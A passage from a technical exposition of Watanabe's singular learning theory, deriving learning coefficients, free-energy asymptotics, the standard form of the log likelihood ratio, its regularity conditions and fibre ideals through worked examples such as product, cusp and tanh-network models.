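Each further pole gives a similar term with a larger power of t. To justify the matching, Watanabe subtracts the first few poles from ζ. The remainder tends to zero as |z| grows, which lets him invert the Mellin transform. Integrating v from 0 to ε gives the power law for V(ε) from the start of the theory, with the same λ and m.

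The last step is to put this v into the Laplace transform and substitute s = nt. The power t^(λ−1) dt becomes n^(−λ) s^(λ−1) ds, and log(1/t) becomes log n − log s. For large n the factor exp(−s) keeps s of moderate size, so log n dominates, and the remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(λ). The result is

Z(n) ≈ C·Γ(λ)/(m − 1)! · n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

Taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The pole nearest zero determines λ because a pole at −λ′ with λ′ > λ contributes only terms of order n^(−λ′), up to logarithms. Lin gives formulas for all the coefficients of the expansion in terms of derivatives of the gamma function.

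### The product model

For the product model, take K = a²b² and integrate over the square [−1, 1]² with respect to area. Dropping the factor 1/2 from K and the factor 1/4 from the prior changes only the constant in −log Z(n). The integral splits into two equal factors:

ζ(z) = (2/(2z + 1))² = 4/(2z + 1)² = 1/(z + 1/2)²

So λ = 1/2, m = 2 and C = 1. The density of states is exactly t^(−1/2) log(1/t) for t between 0 and 1. Since Γ(1/2) = √π, the general formula gives

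Z(n) ≈ √π n^(−1/2) log n

The next term is also known. Replacing log n by log n + γ + 2 log 2, where γ is Euler's constant, leaves an error smaller than exp(−n), because ζ has no other pole. The added constant is about 1.96. At n = 1,000 it raises the estimate of Z(n) by 28%, so a numerical test that uses only the leading term will look wrong even when λ and m are right.

Yamada and Watanabe (2018), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, extend the calculation to sums of such products. One of their models has the regression function ax² + b·tanh(cx), Gaussian noise and a true function equal to zero. Its divergence stays between two positive multiples of a² + (bc)². If K is this sum, exp(−nK) splits into a factor for a and a factor for b and c. The integral of the first factor is of order n^(−1/2) and that of the second is of order n^(−1/2) log n, so λ = 1, below d/2 = 3/2,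 and m = 2. For a sum of g squared products with no variable in common, Yamada and Watanabe find λ = g/2 and m = d − g + 1.

Replacing ax² by ax changes the answer, because tanh(cx) is close to cx for small c and the two terms can cancel. The divergence is comparable to (a + bc)² + b²c⁶. With a + bc as a coordinate in place of a, the first square contributes 1/2 to λ, and b²c⁶ contributes 1/6, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/6. Hence λ = 2/3 and m = 1.

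### The cusp model

Now take K = (b² − a³)² on the same square. The exponents from the three blow-ups give one ratio for each curve:

- E₁: (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2
- E₂: (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2
- E₃: (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12
- the original curve: (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2

The minimum ratio is 5/12, and only E₃ attains it, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1. A regular model of the same dimension would have λ = d/2 = 1. The other three curves all cross E₃, but they do not raise m because their ratios are larger.

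The constant C can be found from a single chart. In the coordinates a = u²q and b = u³q², we have K = u¹²q⁶(q − 1)² and a Jacobian of u⁴q². The chart covers the whole plane apart from the axes, since q = b²/a³ and u = a²/b. Integrating over u near 0 gives the pole, with coefficient 1/6, and setting z = −5/12 in the other factors leaves an integral along E₃:

C = (1/6) ∫ |q|^(−1/2) |q − 1|^(−5/6) dq ≈ 3.32

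where q runs over the whole real line. The integral converges at q = 0 and q = 1, where the other curves cross, precisely because their ratios exceed 5/12. As a check, V(ε) should be close to (C/λ) ε^(5/12), or 7.96 ε^(5/12). The region |t² − s³| < 1 from the earlier volume calculation does have area 7.96.

Including the pole at −1/2 as well gives

Z(n) ≈ 7.06 n^(−5/12) − 3.54 n^(−1/2)

At n = 1,000 the second term is 28% of the first. This ratio falls only as n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. A straight line fitted to log Z(n) against log n should therefore have a slope visibly different from −5/12 at any practical sample size.

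### Priors that vanish, and boundaries

The exponents h_j include the zeros of the prior as well as those of the Jacobian. In the product model, a prior proportional to |a| gives

ζ(z) = ∫ |a|^(2z+1) da · ∫ |b|^(2z) db = 1/((z + 1)(z + 1/2))

The factor for a now has its pole at −1, so λ is still 1/2 but m falls from 2 to 1, and Z(n) is of order n^(−1/2) without the logarithm. The minimum is unchanged because 1/2 also occurs along the a-axis, where b = 0 and the prior is positive except at the origin. The double pole came from the origin, where the two axes cross and the prior is now zero. A prior proportional to |ab| is zero on both axes and gives λ = 1.

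*On Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2007) gives the general inequality behind this, which is that the threshold with a density is never smaller than the threshold without one. The two are equal if the density is nonzero at some point where the minimum occurs. The inequality concerns densities that stay finite. If the prior is infinite on the zero set, λ can be smaller. For example, a density proportional to |a|^(−1/2) in the product model gives λ = 1/4. Dirichlet priors on the weights of a mixture can be infinite in this way when their hyperparameter is below 1. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) describes a phase transition in mixture models as this hyperparameter changes, with a different λ in each phase.

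The boundary of the parameter set can matter as much as the prior. Lin integrates powers of xy² over two thin triangles with a corner at the origin. On the triangle 0 ≤ y ≤ x, the threshold is 1/2, the ratio for y. On 0 ≤ x ≤ y, it is 2/3, because this triangle touches the line y = 0 only at the origin. Reading the exponents from xy² would wrongly give 1/2 in the second case, even though the function is already a product of powers, because the edge x = y is not a coordinate line. Lin therefore resolves the functions that define the boundary together with K and the prior.

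Jeffreys' prior also vanishes at singular parameters. It does not exist for the product and cusp models, because their two parameters determine a single mean and the Fisher information matrix has determinant zero everywhere. It does exist for a model of a pair of observations, each with variance 1, whose means are a and ab. If both true means are 0, then K = a²(1 + b²)/2, and a uniform prior on the square gives λ = 1/2. The determinant of the Fisher information matrix is a², so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |a|, which moves the pole to −1 and gives λ = 1 = d/2.

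This result holds because the means (a, ab) are the blow-up coordinates of a regular model with two free means, and Jeffreys' prior does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In terms of the means, the prior is uniform, as it would be in the regular model.

Watanabe proves the general bound λ ≥ d/2 on the resolved space. In each chart, the log likelihood ratio is u_1^(k_1) ··· u_d^(k_d) times an analytic function. Differentiating it with respect to u_i lowers the exponent of u_i by at most one. Jeffreys' prior is the square root of a determinant built from all d derivatives, so it is at most a constant times the product of the powers |u_j|^(d·k_j − 1) over the coordinates with k_j > 0. Multiplying by K^z gives u_j the exponent 2k_j z + d·k_j − 1, so the integral over u_j first diverges at z = −d/2 for every k_j > 0. A further blow-up shows that m = 1 if λ = d/2. For a network with one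 hidden layer that can represent the true function, Watanabe finds λ = d/2 and m = 1, the values that BIC assumes, even when the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at the true parameter.

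## Adding random data: the standard form of the log likelihood ratio

The integral Z(n) contains exp(−nK(w)), but the marginal likelihood of real data contains exp(−nK_n(w)) instead. Here

K_n(w) = (1/n) Σ f(X_i, w), with f(x, w) = log( q(x) / p(x|w) )

is the empirical divergence, the average of the log likelihood ratio f over the sample. Its expectation is K(w), and the exact formula is

Z_n = exp(−nS_n) ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw

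For large n, K_n is close to K, but we can't ignore the difference. The parameters that matter have K(w) of order 1/n, so nK(w) is of order 1 there. The variance of f is about 2K(w), so nK_n(w) has a standard deviation of about √(2nK(w)), which is also of order 1. The random part of the exponent is therefore of the same order as the systematic part.

### Why the noise has no limit at a true parameter

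To compare the two parts, divide the random part by √K:

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) · ξ_n(w)

ξ_n(w) = (1/√n) Σ (K(w) − f(X_i, w)) / √K(w)

Where K(w) > 0, ξ_n(w) is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 by the central limit theorem. At a true parameter, the fraction defining ξ_n(w) is 0/0, and Watanabe points out that its limit need not be unique.

The simplest example is a pair of observations (x, y), each Gaussian with variance 1, whose means a and b are free parameters. If both true means are 0, then

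f = (a² + b²)/2 − ax − by, K = (a² + b²)/2

As (a, b) approaches the origin along a ray at angle θ to the a-axis, f/√K tends to −√2 (x cos θ + y sin θ). This limit is a different function of the data for each θ, so no value at the origin makes f/√K continuous.

Blowing up the origin solves this problem because the exceptional curve has a separate point for each direction. Put a = √2 r cos θ and b = √2 r sin θ, so that K = r². Then

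f = r · ( r − √2 (x cos θ + y sin θ) )

The second factor is analytic in r and θ, including at r = 0. The direction of approach is now the coordinate θ, and the limit as r → 0 is an analytic function of θ.

Because this model is regular, the classical theory can expand f to first order around the single true parameter, without using the blow-up or dividing by √K. In a singular model, the true parameters may form crossing curves, and the first-order term may vanish at some of these parameters.

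### Deriving the standard form

Let g be a resolution of K, so that K(g(u)) = u^(2k), where u^(2k) denotes the product u_1^(2k_1) ··· u_d^(2k_d). We want to show that f(x, g(u)) is divisible by u^k. Suppose first that q is realizable.

The first step bounds the second moment of f by a multiple of its mean. Yamada and Watanabe use the function F(y) = y + e^(−y) − 1. Since q·e^(−f) = p, and p integrates to 1,

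K(w) = ∫ q(x) F(f(x, w)) dx

For small y, F(y) is close to y²/2. Near the zero set, K is therefore close to half of E[f²], where E denotes the expectation over X drawn from q. It follows that, for some constant c,

E[f(X, w)²] ≤ c · K(w)

This inequality is the condition of relatively finite variance. The approximation F(y) ≈ y²/2 fails for data points x at which f is large. *Singularities in learning theory and desingularization* (Takamura and Aoyagi, 2014) includes a condition in its statement of Watanabe's theorem that controls such points. The integral of M(x)² times the largest model density near the zero set must be finite, where M(x) is the largest value of |f(x, w)| over the parameters.

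The second step uses the product form of K. Take a coordinate u_1 with k_1 > 0 and expand f(x, g(u)) in powers of u_1. If the expansion began with u_1^j for some j < k_1, then E[f²] would shrink like u_1^(2j). That is too slow, because the inequality bounds E[f²] by a multiple of u_1^(2k_1). Every term therefore contains at least k_1 factors of u_1. Repeating the argument for the other coordinates gives

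f(x, g(u)) = u^k · a(x, u)

where a(x, u) is analytic in u. (This function a is unrelated to the parameter a of the small models.) Both steps are necessary, as Watanabe (2010) stresses in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*. In the model with two free means, the inequality holds in the original coordinates too, but √(a² + b²) is not analytic at the origin, so f cannot be an analytic multiple of it.

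Taking expectations gives u^(2k) = u^k · E[a(X, u)], so a(X, u) has mean u^k. Now define

ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ ( u^k − a(X_i, u) )

Averaging f = u^k · a over the sample gives the standard form:

K_n(g(u)) = u^(2k) − (1/√n) u^k ξ_n(u)

Every model that satisfies the conditions has this form in every chart. Two models can differ only in the exponents, the prior factor and the random function ξ_n.

Papers differ in the sign of ξ_n. Takamura and Aoyagi, and Watanabe (2010), define ξ_n with a(X_i, u) − u^k but keep the minus sign in the standard form. This slip does not affect the limit theorems, because a Gaussian process with mean 0 has the same distribution as its negative.

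### The limit of ξ_n

At each fixed u, ξ_n(u) is a normalised sum of independent terms with mean 0. Its covariance is the same for every n:

E[ξ_n(u) ξ_n(v)] = E[a(X, u) a(X, v)] − u^k v^k

If q is realizable, the variance of ξ_n is exactly 2 at every point of the zero set, because dividing K ≈ E[f²]/2 by u^(2k) gives 1 = E[a²]/2. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) describes E[a(X, u) a(X, v)] as a generalised Fisher information matrix. This generalised matrix stays informative at parameters where the ordinary one is singular.

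In the model with two free means, let G_1 and G_2 be the sums of the x's and the y's, each divided by √n. Then

ξ_n = √2 (G_1 cos θ + G_2 sin θ)

Two independent Gaussian numbers determine the whole function, and the covariance between the directions θ and θ′ is 2 cos(θ − θ′).

A neural network with one hidden unit needs more than two numbers. Let the response be a·tanh(bx) plus Gaussian noise S with variance 1, and let the true function be zero. The divergence is a²b² times a positive analytic function of b, so it is already in normal crossing form. Along the line a = 0,

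ξ_n(b) = √2 · (1/√n) Σ S_i tanh(bX_i) / √(E[tanh²(bX)])

This is the correlation between the noise and the function tanh(bx), as a function of b. As b tends to 0, the normalised function tends to a multiple of x, so ξ_n also has a limit where the line meets the other axis.

The free energy is an integral over u, so the proof needs ξ_n to converge as a whole function, not just at each point separately. Takamura and Aoyagi define ξ_n as converging in law to a random function ξ if the expectation of every bounded continuous function of ξ_n converges to that of ξ. This definition treats ξ_n as a point in the space of continuous functions, where the distance between two functions is the largest absolute difference between their values. Convergence in this sense requires both the central limit theorem at finitely many points and tightness, which means that for every ε > 0, a single compact set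 of continuous functions contains ξ_n with probability above 1 − ε for all n. Tightness rules out random functions whose spikes get narrower and narrower as n increases.

Tightness follows from analyticity. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) bounds the coefficients of the power series for f by M(x) divided by powers of the radii of convergence, where M has finite moments. This bound controls both the largest value of ξ_n and its gradient. The limit ξ is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, and its mean and covariance determine it.

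### The free energy formula

The proof first discards the parameters with K(w) ≥ ε. Let η_n(w) = √n (K(w) − K_n(w)), which also converges in law as a random function on the parameter set. On the discarded region

nK_n(w) ≥ nε − √n · sup|η_n|

The region therefore contributes at most exp(−nε + √n sup|η_n|) to the integral, which is less than any power of 1/n. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) lets the cutoff shrink with n and discards every parameter with K(w) ≥ n^(−r), for any r below 1/2.

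What remains is a finite sum of integrals over charts. Cut each chart along its coordinate planes and reverse signs where necessary, so that all coordinates are non-negative and u^k = √K. Each integral is then

∫ exp( −n u^(2k) + √n u^k ξ_n(u) ) u^h ψ(u) du

where ψ collects the smooth positive factors. Now substitute t = n u^(2k). The exponent becomes −t + √t ξ_n(u), and n no longer appears in it explicitly.

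The amount of prior near each value of t comes from the density of states, evaluated at t/n. To leading order it contributes

n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) t^(λ−1) dt du*

The measure du* describes where on the resolved zero set this prior lies. It is concentrated where the m coordinates with ratio λ are all zero, and it gives each remaining coordinate the weight u_j^(h_j − 2λk_j). These exponents are greater than −1 because the other ratios exceed λ. For the cusp they are −1/2 and −5/6, the same exponents as in the integral along E₃ that gave the constant C. Therefore

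exp(nS_n) Z_n ≈ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) ∫ du* ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) dt

with t running from 0 to infinity. Taking minus the logarithm gives

F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + χ(ξ_n) + o_p(1)

where χ(ξ_n) is minus the logarithm of the double integral, and o_p(1) is a remainder that tends to 0 in probability. Apart from nS_n, the data enter the main terms only through χ(ξ_n). Since χ is continuous, χ(ξ_n) converges in law to χ(ξ). It is the O_p(1) term of the original expansion, and λ and m are the same as in the calculation without noise.

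The inequality |√t ξ| ≤ (t + ξ²)/2 limits the effect of the noise. The double integral lies between constant multiples of exp(−‖ξ_n‖²/2) and exp(‖ξ_n‖²/2), where ‖ξ_n‖ is the maximum of |ξ_n|. In the regression paper, Watanabe also bounds the relative error of the approximation by 1/log n times a factor that depends on the gradient of ξ_n. This bound shrinks slowly, so even a correct λ may fit simulated free energies poorly at moderate n.

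For the product model the random term is explicit. The model has mean ab, so the data enter only through G, the sum of the observations divided by √n, and nK_n = n(ab)²/2 − √n·ab·G. With the uniform prior on the square,

F_n = nS_n + (1/2) log n − log log n − G²/2 + 0.47 + o_p(1)

The term −G²/2 has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.7, compared with the penalty of 1.5 at n = 1,000. The noise therefore lowers the free energy on average. This holds in general because, by Jensen's inequality, the mean of F_n − nS_n is at most −log Z(n).

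In the cusp model, the random term is asymmetric in G because, near the cusp, the prior gives small positive values of b² − a³ a total weight √3 times that of small negative values. A positive sample mean therefore lowers the free energy more than a negative one of the same size.

The standard form also shows why maximum likelihood behaves differently from Bayesian estimation. For fixed ξ_n, the smallest value of u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n/√n is −ξ_n²/(4n), so the best fit improves the log likelihood by the largest value of ξ_n²/4 on the zero set. In the network with one hidden unit, maximum likelihood searches over all b for the function tanh(bx) that best matches the noise. The limiting Bayesian term depends only on ξ at a = b = 0, because both coordinates have ratio 1/2 and du* is concentrated where they cross. In the 2012 paper, Watanabe warns against replacing w_0 by the maximum likelihood estimate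 in the formula for singular models. The resulting difference in log likelihood stays bounded in probability, but its mean can be far larger than the regular value d/2.

The standard form also yields the generalization error and a second constant, the singular fluctuation. According to *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025), this constant affects prediction but does not appear in the expansion of the free energy.

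### The conditions, and where the proof uses them

*From Global to Local* (2025) lists the technical conditions in a form close to Watanabe's. Including the assumption about the data, there are six conditions.

1. The data are independent draws from q. The central limit theorem for ξ_n uses this. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to data that are not identically distributed, under an adapted variance condition.

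2. The parameter set is compact, has interior points, and is the solution set of finitely many analytic inequalities. Compactness gives finitely many charts and keeps the largest value of ξ_n finite. It also excludes models in which K approaches zero at infinity. Resolving the boundary functions requires the inequalities to be analytic.

3. Every p(x|w) has the same support as q. Otherwise f can be infinite, or the integral of q·e^(−f) can be less than 1, and the argument with F breaks down. For example, let the truth be uniform on [0, 1] and the model uniform on [0, w]. For w > 1 the divergence is log w, which grows linearly from w = 1, and for w < 1 it is infinite. The coefficient of log n is 1, although d/2 is only 1/2.

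4. The function f is analytic in w with values in L^s(q). Near each parameter it is a convergent power series in w whose coefficients are functions of x with finite s-th moments under q. This makes K analytic, so that Hironaka's theorem applies, and it makes a(x, u) analytic and ξ_n tight. A Gaussian model with unknown mean fails the condition if q has infinite variance, because f is linear in x. ReLU networks can fail it because they are not analytic in their parameters.

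5. The prior is a product φ_1φ_2, with φ_1 ≥ 0 analytic and φ_2 > 0 smooth. One resolves φ_1 together with K, and φ_2 becomes part of ψ. A prior proportional to exp(−1/w²) near a true parameter w = 0 does not qualify, and for K = w² it gives no power law for V(ε). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) adds that the set 0 < K(w) ≤ ε must have positive prior probability for every ε > 0. Without this, the zeta function may have no pole.

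6. The log likelihood ratio has relatively finite variance. The divisibility of f by u^k depends on it.

The required s depends on the theorem. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* states the free energy formula for s ≥ 2, whereas Watanabe assumes s ≥ 6 in the 2012 paper. The regression paper requires s ≥ 8 or s ≥ 12 because it proves that averages converge, which requires higher moments than convergence in law does.

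*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (Zhou, Ng and Zhang, 2026) verifies the conditions for linear Gaussian causal models with correlated errors. It has to restrict the parameters so that the eigenvalues of the error covariance matrix stay between two fixed positive numbers. Without the lower limit, the covariance could become degenerate and the log density unbounded.

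### When relatively finite variance fails

If no parameter gives q, we use a parameter w_0 that minimises the divergence from q as the new reference point. We redefine f as log(p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)) and K(w) as its expectation, so K(w) is the excess of the divergence over its minimum. In the free energy formula, nL_n(w_0) replaces nS_n, where L_n is the average log loss.

With these definitions, relatively finite variance is no longer automatic. It holds in the regular case, where K grows at least quadratically away from w_0 and E[f²] at most quadratically. It can also hold for singular models. For example, suppose the product model assumes variance 1 but the true variance is 2. Then K is still a²b²/2 and E[f²] is close to 2a²b², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 as before. Only the noise changes, with ξ_n having variance 4 instead of 2 on the zero set.

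In the 2010 paper, Watanabe gives a sufficient condition called renormalizability. Let p_0 be the best distribution in the model. Near the best parameters, the excess K(w) must be at least a fixed positive multiple of the divergence from p_0 to p(x|w). So a parameter that fits the truth almost as well as w_0 must give almost the same distribution as p_0. Watanabe proves that this condition implies the standard form and the usual learning curves, even if the truth is unrealizable and the model is singular.

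The condition clearly fails when two different distributions fit the truth equally well. Let q be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two best candidates be Gaussian with variance 1 and means 1 and −1. Both have divergence 1/2 from q. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at x is 2x, so their total log likelihoods differ by

2(X_1 + ... + X_n) = 2√n · G

where G is a standard Gaussian variable. The expected difference is zero, but its standard deviation is 2√n, or 63 at n = 1,000. Relatively finite variance would require E[(2X)²] = 4 to be at most a multiple of zero. If these two are the only candidates and have equal prior weight, then

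F_n = nS_n + n/2 − √n |G| + log 2 + o_p(1)

The random term has mean −0.80√n, which is −25 at n = 1,000. By comparison, log n is 6.9.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, prove the general result for finitely many best distributions, assuming that relatively finite variance holds around each one separately:

E[F_n] = nL(w_0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂−1) log log n + O(1)

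Here L(w_0) is the expected log loss of the best distributions, and μ is the expected maximum of a Gaussian vector with one entry per distribution. For two best distributions, μ = √(V/(2π)), where V is the variance of the difference between their log densities. In the example, this gives μ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The coefficient λ̂ is an average of the local learning coefficients, weighted by the probability that each distribution fits the sample best. With two candidates whose local coefficients are 1/2 and 1, λ̂ is 3/4, whereas the zeta function of K would give the smaller value, 1/2.

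Nagayasu and Watanabe also show that, if the expected prediction loss has an asymptotic expansion, the loss is L(w_0) − μ/(2√n) to order 1/√n. Bayesian prediction then has a lower expected loss than the best single distribution in the model. In the Gaussian example, the gain comes from samples in which neither candidate fits clearly better than the other, which occur with probability of order 1/√n. For these samples, the posterior mixes the two candidates, and the mixture is closer to the true distribution than either one.

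Their numerical test fits a single sigmoid σ(ax + b) to a symmetric function that rises, stays flat and then falls. The best fits are a rising sigmoid and its mirror image, with a = ±5.13 and b = 7.71. For sample sizes from 100 to 600, the simulated free energy differed from the formula by a roughly constant amount, which is consistent with the formula's O(1) term.

A unique best distribution does not guarantee relatively finite variance either. In Watanabe's 2010 example, the data are pairs (x, y) with true mean (0, 0), the model has mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), and all variances are 1. The squared distance of the model's mean from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so a = 0 is the unique best parameter and K = a⁴/2. But near (0, 1) the model's means follow the unit circle very closely, so moving along the curve changes the distribution at first order in a but hardly changes its distance from the truth.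 For small a, E[f²] is therefore close to a², and its ratio to K is unbounded.

The zeta function of a⁴/2 gives λ = 1/4, but this λ does not describe the free energy. The main terms of the exponent are

nK_n ≈ na⁴/2 − √n · a · G

where G is now the sum of the x's divided by √n. The terms balance when a is of order n^(−1/6), and both are then of order n^(1/3). Minimising over a shows that the noise lowers the free energy by about 0.60 |G|^(4/3) n^(1/3). The posterior is concentrated around the minimum with width of order n^(−1/3), so even the coefficient of log n is 1/3 instead of 1/4. Watanabe finds that the prediction loss differs from its limit by an amount of order n^(−2/3), compared with the usual 1/n.

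Nagayasu and Watanabe expect √n to be the largest possible order of such corrections. When the other conditions hold, the noise in the exponent is at most √n times the largest value of |η_n|. This largest value stays bounded in probability, so the noise can lower the free energy by at most order √n.

In applications the truth is unknown, so relatively finite variance is hard to verify. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ for neural networks. In some of their experiments a network of the same kind generates the labels, so the truth is realizable and the condition holds automatically. They write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. They also note that the standard conditions are sufficient but not necessary for many of the theory's results.

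## Replacing the divergence by simpler polynomials

The divergence K is usually an integral with no closed form. For a regression network with two hyperbolic-tangent units, it contains the mean of tanh(bX)·tanh(dX), which depends on the input distribution and rarely simplifies. But λ and m depend only on the size of K near its zero set, up to constant factors, so a polynomial that stays within constant factors of K there can replace it.

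### Equivalent functions

Let K and H be non-negative analytic functions near a true parameter. Lin calls them equivalent if there are positive constants c_1 and c_2 with

c_1 H(w) ≤ K(w) ≤ c_2 H(w)

throughout a neighbourhood. If H(w) < ε/c_2, then K(w) < ε, and if K(w) < ε, then H(w) < ε/c_1. The volumes of nearly true parameters therefore satisfy

V_H(ε/c_2) ≤ V_K(ε) ≤ V_H(ε/c_1)

Dividing ε by a constant changes ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1) only by a constant factor in the limit, so K and H have the same λ and m. The right-hand inequality alone, K ≤ c_2 H, implies that λ for K is at most λ for H, so any upper bound on K gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient.

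A polynomial with the same lowest-order terms as K can have a different λ. For the regression function ax + b·tanh(cx) with true function zero, K is equivalent to (a + bc)² + b²c⁶, and λ = 2/3. Although b²c⁶ has degree 8 and is small near the origin, dropping it lowers λ to 1/2. The remaining polynomial, (a + bc)², is not equivalent to K because it is zero everywhere on the surface a = −bc and K is not.

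For a model of finitely many outcomes with probabilities p_i(w), Lin proves that K is equivalent to Σ (p_i(w) − q_i)², provided every true probability q_i is positive. The proof uses the function −log t + t − 1, which lies between two positive multiples of (t − 1)² when t is near 1. Multiplying this function by q_i at t = p_i/q_i and summing over i gives K, because the linear terms cancel when both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The condition on q_i is necessary. If a coin always lands heads and the model gives tails probability w, then K = −log(1 − w), which is close to w, so λ = 1. The sum of squares is 2w², which would give λ = 1/2.

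Lin applies this to a table of 132 schizophrenic patients, classified by how often relatives visited and how long they stayed in hospital. The model has nine parameters and mixes two distributions, under each of which the two classifications are independent. It can produce only 3 × 3 tables of rank at most 2 whose entries add up to 1, a set of dimension 7. Taking the maximum likelihood distribution as the truth, Lin finds λ = 7/2. The exact log marginal likelihood is −273.19. The approximation with 7/2 gives −275.92, and BIC with 9/2 gives −280.80.

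In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) use the same replacement to study Bayesian inference over the codes of Turing machines, where w gives the probabilities of misreading each entry of the code. They replace K by an equivalent polynomial H and expand H at the code of a correct machine. Half the second derivative of H in w_i and w_j is the mean over inputs x of g_i(x)g_j(x), where g_i(x) is the number of ways one misreading of entry i makes the output wrong. If a machine corrects such errors as it runs, many low-order terms of H vanish, which gives upper bounds on λ. The exact algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues for two-parameter models also requires a polynomial as input.

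### Regression with Gaussian noise

Suppose that the response is f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and that the true regression function is f_0(x). Then

K(w) = ½ E[ (f(X, w) − f_0(X))² ]

Let X have a positive density on a bounded interval around 0, and suppose that for w near w_0 the difference has a convergent power series on a slightly larger interval:

f(x, w) − f_0(x) = c_0(w) + c_1(w) x + c_2(w) x² + ...

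The model equals the truth exactly when every coefficient c_j(w) is zero. That is an infinite list of conditions, but a finite part of it controls the rest. The ring of convergent power series in w is Noetherian, which means that finitely many elements generate each of its ideals. So there is a number J such that every later coefficient is a combination of the first ones,

c_j(w) = Σ h_ji(w) c_i(w), with i from 0 to J

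where the multipliers h_ji are analytic. Substituting this into the series and collecting terms gives

f(x, w) − f_0(x) = Σ c_i(w) e_i(x, w), with e_i(x, w) = x^i + Σ h_ji(w) x^j

where the last sum runs over j > J. It converges because a classical division theorem supplies multipliers no larger than a constant times the maximum of |c_j|.

K is now a quadratic form in c_0, ..., c_J whose matrix has entries ½ E[e_i(X, w) e_k(X, w)]. This matrix is positive definite at w_0. Any nontrivial combination of the e_i contains a power of x no higher than J, which the later terms cannot cancel, so the combination is a nonzero analytic function with positive mean square. By continuity, the eigenvalues stay between two positive constants near w_0. Hence K is equivalent to c_0² + ... + c_J².

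For the network a·tanh(bx) with truth zero, the series is

a·tanh(bx) = ab·x − (ab³/3) x³ + (2ab⁵/15) x⁵ − ...

Every coefficient is a multiple of the first, ab, so K is equivalent to a²b², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2 as in the product model. If X is uniform on [−1, 1] and |b| ≤ 1, K lies between 0.096a²b² and 0.167a²b², because tanh(u)/u lies between 0.76 and 1 for |u| ≤ 1.

With two units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), the coefficients are constant multiples of ab + cd, ab³ + cd³, ab⁵ + cd⁵ and so on. The first two are enough, because

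ab⁵ + cd⁵ = (b² + d²)(ab³ + cd³) − b²d²(ab + cd)

and the same recursion produces each later coefficient from the two before it. This justifies the polynomial (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)² from which Watanabe obtained λ = 2/3.

The input distribution matters too. If X takes only the values 1 and −1, then K is exactly ½(a·tanh b + c·tanh d)². Only one function has to vanish for K to be zero, and λ falls to 1/2.

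### The fibre ideal

Let f_1, ..., f_k be analytic functions whose sum of squares is equivalent to K. The fibre ideal is the set of all combinations h_1f_1 + ... + h_kf_k with analytic h_i, and the functions f_i are its generators. The name comes from Lin's doctoral thesis and refers to the fibre, the set of parameters that give the true distribution.

An ideal has many sets of generators, and Lin proves that they all give the same λ and m. If g_1, ..., g_l also generate the ideal, then each g_j is a combination Σ h_i f_i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

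g_j² ≤ (h_1² + ... + h_k²)(f_1² + ... + f_k²)

The first factor is bounded on a compact set, so Σ g_j² is at most a constant times Σ f_i². Exchanging the two sets of generators gives the reverse inequality, so the two sums are equivalent.

In the two-unit network, we can therefore subtract b²(ab + cd) from ab³ + cd³, which leaves cd(d² − b²). The divergence is equivalent to

(ab + cd)² + c²d²(d² − b²)²

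and the second term now shows directly where the remaining solutions lie: c = 0, d = 0 or d = ±b.

The ideal contains more information than the zero set. For example, ab and ab² both vanish exactly on the two axes, but they generate different ideals, and their squares a²b² and a²b⁴ have λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4. Simplifying the equations in a way that preserves only their solutions, such as replacing b² = 0 with b = 0, can therefore change λ.

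The threshold of an ideal can differ by a factor of two between papers, because they use different conventions. Lin raises the sum of squares to the power −z/2 and gets 2λ, so the ideal generated by a single function f has the same threshold as f. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) uses the power −z and gets λ. A reader can tell which convention a paper uses from the ideal generated by one coordinate, whose threshold is 1 in Lin's convention and 1/2 in the other. The multiplicity is the same in both.

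### Rules for calculating

Since the zero set is compact, finitely many small neighbourhoods cover it, and the integral over their union is of the same order as the largest integral over any one of them. The global pair (λ, m) is therefore the local pair with the smallest λ and, among those, the largest m. It follows that the local λ at any true parameter inside the parameter set is an upper bound for the global λ. Kurumadani uses this bound, which is useful because the geometry is simple at most points of the zero set.

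If K = K_1(x) + K_2(y), where x and y are separate groups of parameters with independent priors, the integral of exp(−nK) is a product, so λ = λ_1 + λ_2 and m = m_1 + m_2 − 1. If K = K_1(x)·K_2(y), the zeta function is a product, so λ is the smaller of λ_1 and λ_2, and m is the multiplicity of the factor with the smaller coefficient, or m_1 + m_2 if the coefficients are equal.

An invertible analytic change of coordinates has a Jacobian that is bounded and bounded away from zero, so it does not change λ or m. If we keep the Jacobian of a blow-up in the integral as part of the prior, we can apply both repeated blow-ups and Newton polyhedra directly to the ideal.

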